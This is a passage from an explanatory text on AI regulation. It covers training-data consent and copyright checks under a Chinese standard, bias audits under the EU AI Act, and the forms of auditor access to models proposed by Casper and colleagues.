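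### Reasons to regulate data anyway

Data requirements are worth having even if they can't be used to predict a model's behaviour, because some of the wrongs they address happen before the model exists. A developer that trains on private medical records without the consent that the law requires has broken the law even if nothing from those records ever appears in the model's answers, so testing the answers would be the wrong way to look for this breach.

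The Chinese standard requires developers to have people's consent, or another legal basis, before training on their personal information, and to get separate consent for sensitive information. The assessor draws at least 4,000 items from the whole of the training data and checks any personal information in them. The pass mark is 100%, so a single item without consent or another legal basis makes the developer non-compliant. This is stricter than the 96% pass mark for harmful content, which allows some violations in the sample, but the sample can still miss rare violations.

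The standard's copyright rules are similar. They require developers to follow the licences of open datasets, keep records of data they collect themselves, and obtain contracts and evidence of origin for data they buy. An assessor can check these documents without querying the model. Countries' laws differ on whether a developer needs permission to train on a particular book, but investigators need to know what the developer copied before a court can decide.

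A data audit can find a cause of discrimination, but it can't establish whether the trained model will discriminate. If a dataset of speech recordings contains very few Black speakers, the developer can record more of them before spending money on training. Article 10 of the AI Act requires this kind of check. The developer still has to test the finished model on each group, because unequal treatment can vary with the random seed even when the training data is the same.

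Records of the training data also help after something goes wrong. If a model starts giving dangerous medical advice, investigators with access to the corpus can search it for that advice, identify the supplier and check which other models used the same source. They may find nothing, since harmful behaviour can also come from data that look harmless or from reinforcement learning, but without the records they could not rule out the simple explanations.

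Casper and colleagues argue more broadly for giving auditors such information, and they distinguish three forms of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations, so the auditor can search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internal processing and fine-tune it to see whether hidden abilities emerge. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built the model, including its training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

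They argue for the third form of access partly because an auditor who knows the data and the training methods can design better tests. They do not propose that auditors read the data instead of testing the model. They think each form of access reveals problems that the others can miss, and that auditors with only black-box access may give the public false confidence.

Developers have reasons to resist giving auditors access. Their data and weights are trade secrets, and each person with access increases the risk of a leak. Training data can also contain personal information that the developer has no right to share. Casper and colleagues reply that companies can have auditors work on site, give them controlled remote access, and bind them to legal duties like those of financial auditors. These safeguards reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it, and their cost may burden small developers more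 than large ones.

The AI Act grants some of this access. Most developers of Annex III systems will assess themselves, but when the Act requires an outside assessor, that assessor can get full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant. It can also run its own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory. It can request access to the trained model's weights, with reasons, only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking compliance. An assessor who suspects a backdoor could therefore be reading the training documents well before it is allowed to examine the weights.
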